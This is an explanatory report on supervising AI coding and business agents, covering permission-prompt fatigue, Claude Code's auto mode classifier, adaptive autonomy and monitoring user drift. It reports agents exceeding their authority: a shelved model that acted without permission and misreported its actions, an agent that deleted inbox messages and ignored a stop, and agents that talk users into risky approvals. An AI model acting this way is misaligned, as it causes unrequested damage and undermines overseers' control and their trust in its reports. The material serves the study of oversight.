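The longest turns also got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. The rise continued smoothly through new model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it bigger tasks. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast and many people were returning from holiday projects to ordinary work.

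Claude also stops to ask questions. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent of its stops and asked for approval or confirmation in 11 percent. These stops help only when the agent recognises that it needs help, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may be asking at the wrong moments.

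### Better oversight or less checking

Anthropic thinks users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, because they can reject an action before the agent takes it. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, the rise in interruptions suggests that people who no longer approve each action are still watching.

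But users may check less as they grow comfortable, and interrupt more for reasons other than catching errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14 percent the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. Some interruptions clearly catch mistakes. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real programming sessions, a user asked for a change to a README file, saw the agent begin installing software instead, and stopped it to repeat the request. Anthropic's interruption rate counts this the same as stopping an agent for being slow.

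Counting interruptions per turn can also mislead if turns differ in length. Suppose a new user's turns contain 5 actions each and an experienced user's contain 20. If the new user interrupts 5 percent of turns, she steps in once every 100 actions. If the experienced user interrupts 9 percent, she steps in about once every 220 actions, less than half as often per action despite interrupting a larger share of turns. The real difference is probably smaller than in this example, since the typical turn hardly changed in length.

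The rise in auto-approval could also occur because users who don't use it are more likely to leave. Imagine 100 new users, of whom 20 always use auto-approval and 80 never do. If all of the 20 stay but only 30 of the 80 do, the share using auto-approval rises from 20 to 40 percent. The most experienced users in Anthropic's data were unusual. The study, published in February 2026, covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

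Anthropic acknowledges two further explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may just have discovered a setting they would have preferred from the start. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Among Anthropic employees, agents' success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This suggests that some of the extra freedom users gave the agents was justified. Because results improved while users intervened less, a count of interventions can't measure the quality of supervision.

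Other research suggests that few users watch an agent continuously. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that the developers interviewed did little monitoring in real time. They more often set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, or reviewed the result. Watching an agent can also be difficult. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that operate graphical interfaces. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions because the display changed too quickly.

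People may also supervise agents least on the hardest work. On Anthropic's service for software developers, a person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of the simplest actions but only 67 percent of the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes misclassified ones with no human involvement as having some.

### Whether experience with agents improves checking

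Experienced users could check less often but more skilfully. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch an agent's errors by giving 36 participants six short Python tasks each. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. In two others, the code visibly failed the checks, and in the last two it was correct.

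Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the cases where they failed, they still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who seldom did. Programming skill helped more. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This suggests that users need to know the work itself and can't rely on practice with agents instead.

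In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the compulsory check, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also went a larger share of the time without typing, which they may have spent reading or thinking. A log of clicks and interruptions would not record this kind of attention.

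A visible failure may make people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correctly completed task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. If the pattern holds, users of an agent that usually works well will get few reminders to check its work closely.

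### What happens after many prompts

Experience can also weaken supervision through habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work. The rejected plans show that users are willing to refuse some requests.

The 97 percent approval rate alone doesn't prove that users have stopped reading. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands, and a user who approved everything without reading would approve 100 percent. To tell the two apart, researchers have to plant a command that everyone should refuse.

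Anthropic commissioned such a test from a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a test environment. The testers were told only that it was a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, its automated reviewer, on the same commands.

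| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89 percent. Together they would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone.

The testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. It is fair if the command was timed at random. If the timing was not random, people who click through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, and Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose it. The figures also cover only single sessions, so they don't show whether users' attention recovers overnight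 or keeps falling for months.

Several features of the test limit how well its results apply to ordinary work. The testers' own code wasn't at risk, which may have made them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes are ambiguous. The comparison also counts only missed dangers, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

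Developers' accounts also suggest habituation. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 who used Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Codex and other agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time and 20.6 percent said they approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Still, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, and 76.6 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Habituation may be weaker for requests that look risky, although Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

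Poor prompts can make the problem worse. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most commercial products show users a raw command on a single line. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets everything in the script run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 user reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. Some users had turned prompts off because they would otherwise have faced hundreds in a session.

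People can supervise agents much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that overreached.

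That is more than four times the catch rate in Anthropic's test, but the conditions were very different. Yan described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants had good reason to stay alert. The session also ended after 18 actions, before participants could get very tired. Some unwanted actions were nearly harmless, including a call to confirm a flight, which 88 percent of participants approved.

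Yan also tested whether fewer prompts would make people more careful with the ones that remained. For a second group, a model screened the actions and showed users only ten, including all seven unwanted ones. This group blocked 53.9 percent of the unwanted actions, no better than the group that saw every prompt. A third group wrote standing rules in advance but mostly chose to have the assistant ask each time, and blocked only about 40 percent. Some of its members joined later without random assignment, so its result is less reliable. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, which suggests that users can feel in charge while approving actions they never asked for.

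### Auto mode and the new default

Claude Code's auto mode is meant to reduce interruptions while keeping some protection. When Claude tries to take an action that could cause damage, a separate model called a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to allow it. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude normally looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

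On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It remained optional for large organisations at first, but the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the default on every plan from version 2.1.283. On 22 October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it, and others can switch back.

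The change also affects how later users gain experience. Before letting the agent work alone, the people in Anthropic's February study started with prompts and could learn from them what it usually did. Someone who starts in auto mode may never go through that stage.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. The agent had done serious damage that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

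This comparison is weaker than the test because users choose the mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes leaving auto mode when the agent works on live infrastructure so that he can verify each action himself. If others do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious damage, so they could result in more damage even if manual review works just as well.

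Auto mode also did less well on real mistakes than readers might expect from its 89 percent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's wishes. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The same version wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees.

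The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He was most concerned about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

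### Who makes the decision

Automated review might seem to return control to the user, because she no longer has to answer hundreds of prompts and can focus on deciding what the agent should do and checking the result. If her approvals were mostly reflexive, she gives up little protection, and Anthropic's test suggests she gains a good deal.

But a reviewer that the provider built decides on each action instead of the user. OpenAI offers a similar arrangement for its programming agent, Codex, and describes it in the documentation as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent's limits do stay the same, but the user sees far fewer of its requests. In an illustrative example from OpenAI, an agent takes 10,000 actions, 720 of which would need the user's approval in manual mode. The automated reviewer approves 713 and denies seven, and the user hears about three.

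Users of auto mode can still shape the classifier's decisions by specifying which systems to trust, what to block and what exceptions to allow, or they can turn the mode off. But Anthropic wrote the rest of the classifier's instructions, including how to judge whether the user has authorised an action. Auto mode also suspends any user-written rule broad enough to let almost any command run. This is sensible protection against a careless rule, but it means the provider's judgement overrides the user's until she switches modes.

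The user also knows what she meant, which the classifier has to infer. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. A user who read the approval prompt carefully would know she hadn't meant that. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who read every prompt carefully, and recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

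The fallback to manual approval gives the user back some control, but only after the classifier has blocked the agent several times. The user may not have been following the agent's work. If Ruth has spent the past hour on another client's accounts, she will have to work out what the agent was trying to do before she can give a sensible answer.

Automated review therefore probably makes results safer for most users, but it also gives the provider more control over how those results are produced. The provider can change the reviewer for everyone at once, just as it can change the agent. Users also come to depend on one company for both the agent's work and the review of it. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had begun building his own reviewer, which approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. According to Vorwerck, he shelved it when auto mode became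 available.

Zhou still reviews Claude's comments on his colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. With a similar setting, Ruth could read every message to a customer before the agent sent it and still let the agent search her records without her approval.

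## How a system's autonomy can be adjusted to evidence and stakes

Under adaptive autonomy, what a system may do without asking depends on the evidence about its work and how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose Ruth's agent may search her records freely but must show her every message before sending it. Under fixed permissions, those rules would stay the same after a thousand faultless messages or three bad ones in a morning. Adjusting them could spare Ruth many prompts while she keeps a say over the actions that matter. But someone has to decide how much evidence is enough and who may change the level of autonomy.

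### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. A single scale doesn't suit Ruth's arrangement, because her agent has much more freedom in one part of the job than in another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. Ruth's agent is highly automated in gathering information and barely automated in carrying out actions.

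Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation changes people's work rather than just replacing some of it. They therefore judged a level of automation first by its effects on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. The table shows how they apply to Ruth's agent as it chases unpaid bills.

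| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Ruth decides whom to chase and asks for a draft when she wants one |
| 2 | Collaborator | Ruth and the agent share out the customers, and she can take over any of its letters |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes the reminders, and asks her how firm to be with an old client |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs her approval |
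| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and she can only read the log or shut it down |

In this scheme, autonomy is a design decision, not a consequence of capability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every step, while a weak one may run unattended on a simple job. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the range of actions an agent's tools allow. An agent with only a calculator could run all day without supervision and do little harm. Ruth can therefore restrain her agent by requiring it to get her approval before acting or by taking away a tool.

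*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction for organisations. Its "allowed autonomy level" reflects how much accountability an organisation will accept for an agent, regardless of what the agent can do.

Autonomy levels from different scales aren't interchangeable. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that some scales grade the agent's performance, some its role and some the user's role. For example, "consultant" is level 2 on one of these scales, where it describes an AI that does substantial work only when a person calls on it, but level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where it describes the user.

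### When an agent should ask

A level describes the general arrangement, but an agent at level 3 or 4 still has to decide whether to ask the user before taking a particular action. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz worked out how a much simpler program could make this decision. LookOut, a Microsoft research prototype from the late 1990s, read incoming emails and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

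LookOut chose between acting, asking and doing nothing by expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that if the user wants an appointment, acting is worth 1, asking 0.9 and doing nothing 0.4, and that if the user doesn't want one, they are worth 0, 0.7 and 1. Doing nothing is then best when the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 0.375, asking is best from 0.375 to 0.875, and acting is best above 0.875. If an unwanted appointment were only a small nuisance, worth 0.4 instead of 0, acting would be best above 0.75.

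Horvitz pointed out that these thresholds should change with the situation, since an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is absorbed in something else. LookOut's users could also set both thresholds themselves to control how readily it interrupted them.

LookOut had to guess whether a person wanted help. An agent already assigned a task must consider whether its next action is right and whether the user would notice an error. Let p be the chance that the action is right, L the loss if it is wrong, r the chance that the user catches an error when asked, and c the loss from asking.

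Without a question, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. With one, the user stops a share r of the wrong actions, so the expected loss falls to (1 − p) × (1 − r) × L, but the question itself costs c. Asking pays when the reduction is larger than the cost:

(1 − p) × r × L > c

Say Ruth's agent is right 98 percent of the time, a wrong message costs her $500 in lost goodwill, and each request for her approval takes a dollar's worth of her time. If she reads carefully and catches 80 percent of errors, a request is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $500, or $8. If she approves almost everything by reflex and catches 5 percent, it is worth 50 cents, half of what it costs. The requests break even if she catches 10 percent of errors.

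A catch rate of 5 percent is realistic, since it is about what Anthropic's paid testers managed after 50 or more prompts.

### What to do when users catch few errors

In the second result, mistakes are as expensive as before. Over 1,000 actions, the agent would make 20 mistakes, costing Ruth $10,000. Asking about every action would cost another $1,000 and catch one mistake, saving $500. This check costs more than it saves, which is a reason to stop asking in this way but not to give up on checking altogether.

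One remedy is to ask fewer, better-chosen questions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 messages go to new customers or concern large sums, and these account for 15 of the 20 mistakes. Asking only about them costs $100. Even if Ruth still catches only 5 percent of the mistakes, each question is now worth 0.15 × 0.05 × 500, or $3.75. If the rarer prompts also made her more attentive and she caught half the mistakes, each question would be worth $37.50. That improvement is far from certain, because the participants in Yan's trial who saw fewer prompts were no better at blocking unwanted actions, but the $3.75 figure doesn't depend on it.

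The agent can also make its question more useful by pointing out the likely mistake. Instead of "Send 14 reminders?", which gives Ruth nothing to judge, it can ask, "This customer paid on Tuesday. Send the reminder anyway?" If answering took $3 worth of her attention but she caught half the errors, the question would be worth $5 even for an ordinary message.

Standing rules can replace questions only if users are willing to let the rules decide. Most of the rules that people wrote in Yan's trial only told the assistant to ask, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in that group. ConLeash, which *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tests with 16 users, reuses an approval only within limits on the tool and its inputs. Under a similar design, Ruth's approval of one reminder could cover later reminders to the same list of customers but not a refund.

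Another check can replace the user's. A program that compared each reminder with the day's bank receipts might catch 60 percent of the mistakes for 10 cents a message. By the same formula, each check would be worth $6, and fatigue wouldn't make the program less accurate. If no affordable check catches enough errors, the agent shouldn't do the job unsupervised.

### What the rule assumes

The rule is sensitive to p, the agent's chance of being right, which nobody knows exactly. If the agent estimated p at 0.998 when it was really 0.98, it would value a question to a careful Ruth at 80 cents instead of $8, and would not ask it.

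The rule also assumes that a question does no harm beyond its cost. Ruth will sometimes refuse correct actions. If she refuses 2 percent of them and each refusal costs $20 in delay, the value of a question falls by about 39 cents. A question may also make her less attentive to the next one, so its cost should include the errors she later misses. Finally, the rule assumes that her answer prevents the whole loss, which is possible only if she answers in time.

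A 2 percent chance of losing $500 and a 1-in-50,000 chance of losing $500,000 have the same expected loss, $10. Ruth could absorb the first loss, but the second would close her business.

The rule also assumes that questions are useful only for preventing errors, and this assumption matters more for the balance of power. Questions can also keep Ruth in touch with her clients' affairs and in practice at judging the work, even when the agent was right. She may also want to decide some things herself. An agent that followed the rule perfectly could make her safer and still leave her knowing less about her clients every month.

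The user and the provider may also disagree about whether a question is worth asking. Ruth bears the $500 loss, while the provider may lose a customer if its prompts are annoying. If the provider decides when the agent should ask based on its own interests, the agent will ask less often than Ruth would choose.

### How an agent can earn authority

An estimate of p should be based on the agent's record. If the agent's true failure rate is q, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − q)^n. After n trials with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on q is the rate at which this chance is 5 percent. That rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is therefore about 5 percent after 60 trials without a failure and about 1 percent after 300.

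The agent's actual failure rate may be much lower than its bound, but there haven't been enough trials to show it. With one failure, supporting a bound of 5 percent takes 93 trials instead of about 60.

Higher stakes require more evidence. If Ruth will accept an expected loss of $1 per action, a $500 mistake can happen in at most 0.2 percent of actions, and she needs 1,500 trials without such a mistake to support that rate. For a $50,000 mistake, she would need 150,000 trials.

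A trial counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. If checks catch a share d of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n apparently clean trials rises to roughly 3/(n × d). After 60 such trials, the bound is 6.25 percent if checks catch 80 percent of failures, but 100 percent if they catch only 5 percent, in which case the trials are no evidence of reliability. An agent whose user approves its actions by reflex can therefore build up a record with no reported failures while making many mistakes.

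The trials also have to be independent. Sixty reminders written from one template for the same three customers are closer to one trial than to sixty. An agent also should not get unlimited attempts at a clean run. If a failure only reset the count to zero, an agent that fails one time in 20 would still complete 60 clean trials in a row after an average of about 414 trials. After a failure, someone should find and fix the cause before the agent tries again.

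Ruth might sensibly start by having the agent write drafts that she sends herself. After 60 carefully checked drafts without a serious error, the agent could send routine reminders after a ten-minute delay in which she can cancel them. After 300, it could send them immediately while she checks a random one in ten. With these spot checks, she would be slow to notice a decline. If the failure rate rose to 5 percent, she would need to check 20 messages on average to find a bad one, and the agent would have sent about 200 by then.

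### Why an update or a new task restarts the count

The 3/n bound applies only to the agent that did the work. Once the provider replaces the underlying model, Ruth has a different agent, and the bound from the old record doesn't apply to it.

One model's safety record can be a poor guide to how the next version will behave, as OpenAI found in September 2026. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. The model also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that this version went ahead with tasks without asking permission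 and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. Yet Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had regressed on scope and on honesty about what it had or hadn't done. Such dishonesty would damage any system in which an agent earns authority through its record, because an agent that misreports its actions can make that record look clean. The evidence is OpenAI's account of its internal tests, but the company had little to gain from exaggerating its product's faults.

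Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning that a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. The rule for when an agent should ask its user involves the same trade-off, because stopping at every difficulty wastes the user's time and never stopping exposes the user to loss.

If OpenAI had released the update, users who had given GPT-6 Astra wide permissions because it behaved well could have ended up giving the same permissions to a model that deserved them less. Before users rely on a new model, a provider could run it on stored examples of old tasks, in an environment where its actions have no effect. Meanwhile, the agent could drop one level of autonomy instead of dropping to the lowest.

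The count also restarts when the agent takes on a new kind of task, because three hundred reminders sent without error are no evidence that it can handle a refund. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) describes a system for running agents in businesses that gives each skill its own level of trust. In the same call, a sales agent can have full autonomy to assess potential customers but a lower level, called "shadow", for negotiating contracts. If the whole agent had a single level, its success at easy tasks could earn it permission to do harder ones.

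### How authority can be withdrawn

An agent's condition can also change during a task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent should keep its authority during a task only while current evidence justifies it, since permissions that were appropriate at the start may not remain so. This problem is greater for agents that learn or modify themselves during use.

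A natural policy is to grant authority slowly and withdraw it at once. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a policy with six levels of authority, based on a score that combined trust, stability and risk. The system could rise one level only after its score stayed clearly above a threshold for three readings in a row. If the score fell by more than 0.10 between two readings, the policy immediately cut authority to the level the new score supported. The paper compared this with a symmetric policy, which required three readings in a row to either raise or lower authority.

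The researchers ran both policies on the same 100 simulated histories, each with a 20-interval period of worsening conditions. The table gives the average number of those intervals in which the agent had more authority than its score supported.

| How the decline arrived | Fast-withdrawal policy | Symmetric policy |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
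| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

Fast withdrawal worked very well against a sudden decline but failed against a gradual one, because it responded to how quickly the score fell, not to how low it was. For example, a score might drop from 0.60 to 0.30 in six steps of 0.05. The final score supports level 1, but no single step exceeds 0.10, so the agent stays at level 3. The figure in the last row is smaller only because the score took longer to fall below the level the agent already had when the decline was spread over 20 intervals.

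The histories were synthetic, no AI agent took part, and the levels carried no actual permissions, so these numbers don't predict how often a real system would fail. But the blind spot follows from the policy's logic, so it would appear with real data too. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that depends on the score's level, but they haven't tested it. Ruth could use the same idea by returning the agent to drafting as soon as it sends one message to the wrong customer or needs more than two corrections in her last 50 spot checks, however slowly those corrections built up. Other alarms could also trigger a reduction in autonomy.

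### Why irreversible actions need a separate limit

Withdrawing an agent's authority after a failure protects Ruth from the next failure. That is enough if she can repair the damage from the first, but not if the agent has deleted the only copy of a client's records.

A good record offers little reassurance about difficult or high-stakes work, because most records consist of easy work. If an agent has 300 clean trials, of which 290 were routine reminders and 10 involved disputed bills, only those 10 are evidence of how it handles disputed bills, and they support a failure rate of no more than about 26 percent. Rare disasters are also easy to miss. An agent that causes one in every 10,000 actions, on average, has a 97 percent chance of completing 300 actions without one.

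Irreversible actions therefore need a limit that stays in place however well the system behaves. *The Agentic Company OS* requires human approval for legal commitments, refunds above a set amount and hiring decisions, whatever trust the agent has earned elsewhere. Designers can also make some actions reversible, as the ten-minute delay does for Ruth's emails. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) discusses computer networks, where language models have become better at proposing changes. It argues that better proposals alone don't justify the authority to carry them out, and that the approval gates and the means of undoing a change must also work as intended.

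The limit should also be enforced outside the model. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. An instruction in the conversation only influences what a model does, whereas software that blocks unapproved deletions works even when the model doesn't follow instructions.

### Whether users can predict what an agent may do

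Permissions that change over time can confuse the person they protect. Ruth might leave her agent to send reminders overnight and find in the morning that it had stopped at the first one to wait for her approval, although nothing she could see had changed.

Shihab and colleagues found this sort of inconsistency in their policy. Because the policy keeps an agent's level of authority until something triggers a change, two agents in identical conditions can have very different levels. In one case, an agent stayed at level 0 while another with the same readings stayed at level 3. In ordinary simulated runs, about half of the conditions that recurred appeared with two or more levels, even when the researchers matched conditions closely. The simulation had no users, so it doesn't show how much they would mind the inconsistency.

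Fixed permissions avoid the confusion that changing levels can cause, and they are easier to learn. *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (2026) distinguishes agents that work only inside fixed bounds from agents that may adapt under explicit rules, and warns that permissions can widen without notice as one agent hands work to another. A system that adjusts its levels would avoid much of the confusion if it raised them only with the user's agreement and gave a reason whenever it lowered one. *The Agentic Company OS* describes a system that also records every change in a version history, so a person can look up when an agent gained a permission and who granted it.

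For someone with as little work as Ruth, a fixed division between searching and sending may be the better choice anyway. At 20 reminders a month, she would need three months to collect 60 trials and 15 months to collect 300. Her provider replaced the model twice in the first year, so she might never collect 300 trials on one model.

### Who should set the level

The provider can collect evidence about an agent quickly, because its users may together generate 300 trials in a minute. This evidence therefore builds up mainly with the company that sells the agent, and an individual user has to take much of it on trust. The provider also gains when the agent looks reliable enough to need few questions.

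The agent is an even worse judge of when to ask, since an error in its estimate of p can make it miss the cases where it should. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes mathematical models of how materials respond to force and another inspects them. Without inspection, about one in ten of the models Claude Opus 4.7 proposed was physically invalid. The designers made inspection compulsory because they considered it unsafe to let the first agent decide when its work needed checking.

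*The Agentic Company OS* applies the same principle to permissions. Agents can't edit their own trust levels. Only a person can raise one, though a program with fixed rules may lower one after a severe failure. An agent could still get around this limit by persuading the person. Feng and colleagues worry that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could gradually talk a disengaged user into approving risky actions.

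"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, issue autonomy certificates. A developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below a given level of autonomy, and the body would run its own private tests. One such test would have the agent attempt a set of tasks without help, then increase user involvement each round until the agent succeeded often enough. The certificate would name the highest level allowed for a specific combination of model, tools and working environment. A change to any of them could invalidate the certificate, though a minor update might qualify for a faster renewal.

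A certificate would reduce Ruth's reliance on the provider's word, but an outside body can't test every agent on the accounts of three particular restaurants. The certificate could state the most autonomy an agent should have, and Ruth could still choose to give hers less.

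## How drift can be monitored across a relationship

Ruth can count her agent's mistakes, but nobody tracks how she has changed. To detect drift, a monitor would have to follow one person for months and compare her with her earlier self. Handing a third of her decisions to the system would be a large change for Ruth, but some users have delegated that much since their first day.

### Signs of drift

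The monitor needs a baseline for each user, such as Ruth's average over her first two months. It can then track several signs, though each can also have an innocent explanation.

| What to track | Possible drift in Ruth's case | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions delegated | She asks which client to drop, where she used to ask only for the figures | It is tax season |
| Disagreement with the system | She used to correct one reply in five and now corrects one in fifty | The model has improved |
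| Statements that no one else understands | She writes that only the system sees what her brother is like | She has just had a row with him |
| Distress when the system is unavailable | An outage makes her panic | A tax return is due at midnight |
| Contact with other sources of help | She no longer mentions the colleague | She rings the colleague without telling the system |

The monitor can observe only what Ruth does inside the product, so if she doesn't mention other people, that is weak evidence that she has lost touch with them. Time spent is easier to record, and measuring it doesn't require reading her messages. Heavier users in Fang and colleagues' month-long trial ended it lonelier and more dependent, but counting hours would also flag people who are using the product heavily for work, such as a bookkeeper with a deadline.

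In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can find such signs in real conversations. They listed 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the system decide whether one's reaction to a partner was justified. Human coders looked for these behaviours in 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. At least one behaviour appeared in 72 transcripts, but only 12 transcripts contained evidence of harm connected with the AI relationship, so at least five in six of the transcripts with a warning sign showed no such evidence.

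Open-source language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours well enough to meet the researchers' standard. They missed every instance of the other two, which were users saying they had no need to talk to other people and users returning compulsively to the chatbot. The coders had found only five instances of the first behaviour and one of compulsive return, so the test provides little evidence about how detectable either is. Compulsive return is also a pattern across sessions, so login times might be a better way to detect it than text.

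Most of these transcripts were probably too short to show drift. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, the median history covered 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours.

### From single conversations to linked ones

Many safety tests judge one exchange at a time. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) describes SHIELD, a system that supervises AI companions, and tests it on 100 prompts with no earlier conversation. A test like this can catch a companion that tells a user to drop her friends, but it can't detect that she is gradually mentioning them less. Sharma and colleagues used classifiers that read whole conversations, but they explain that privacy restrictions limited them to one transcript at a time.

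*Beyond Simulations* (2026) partly links a user's conversations. It gives a language model summaries of the user's earlier sessions as background but instructs it to judge only the current session. The summaries can help the model interpret an ambiguous remark, but this method wouldn't flag a worrying change that built up over twenty individually acceptable sessions.

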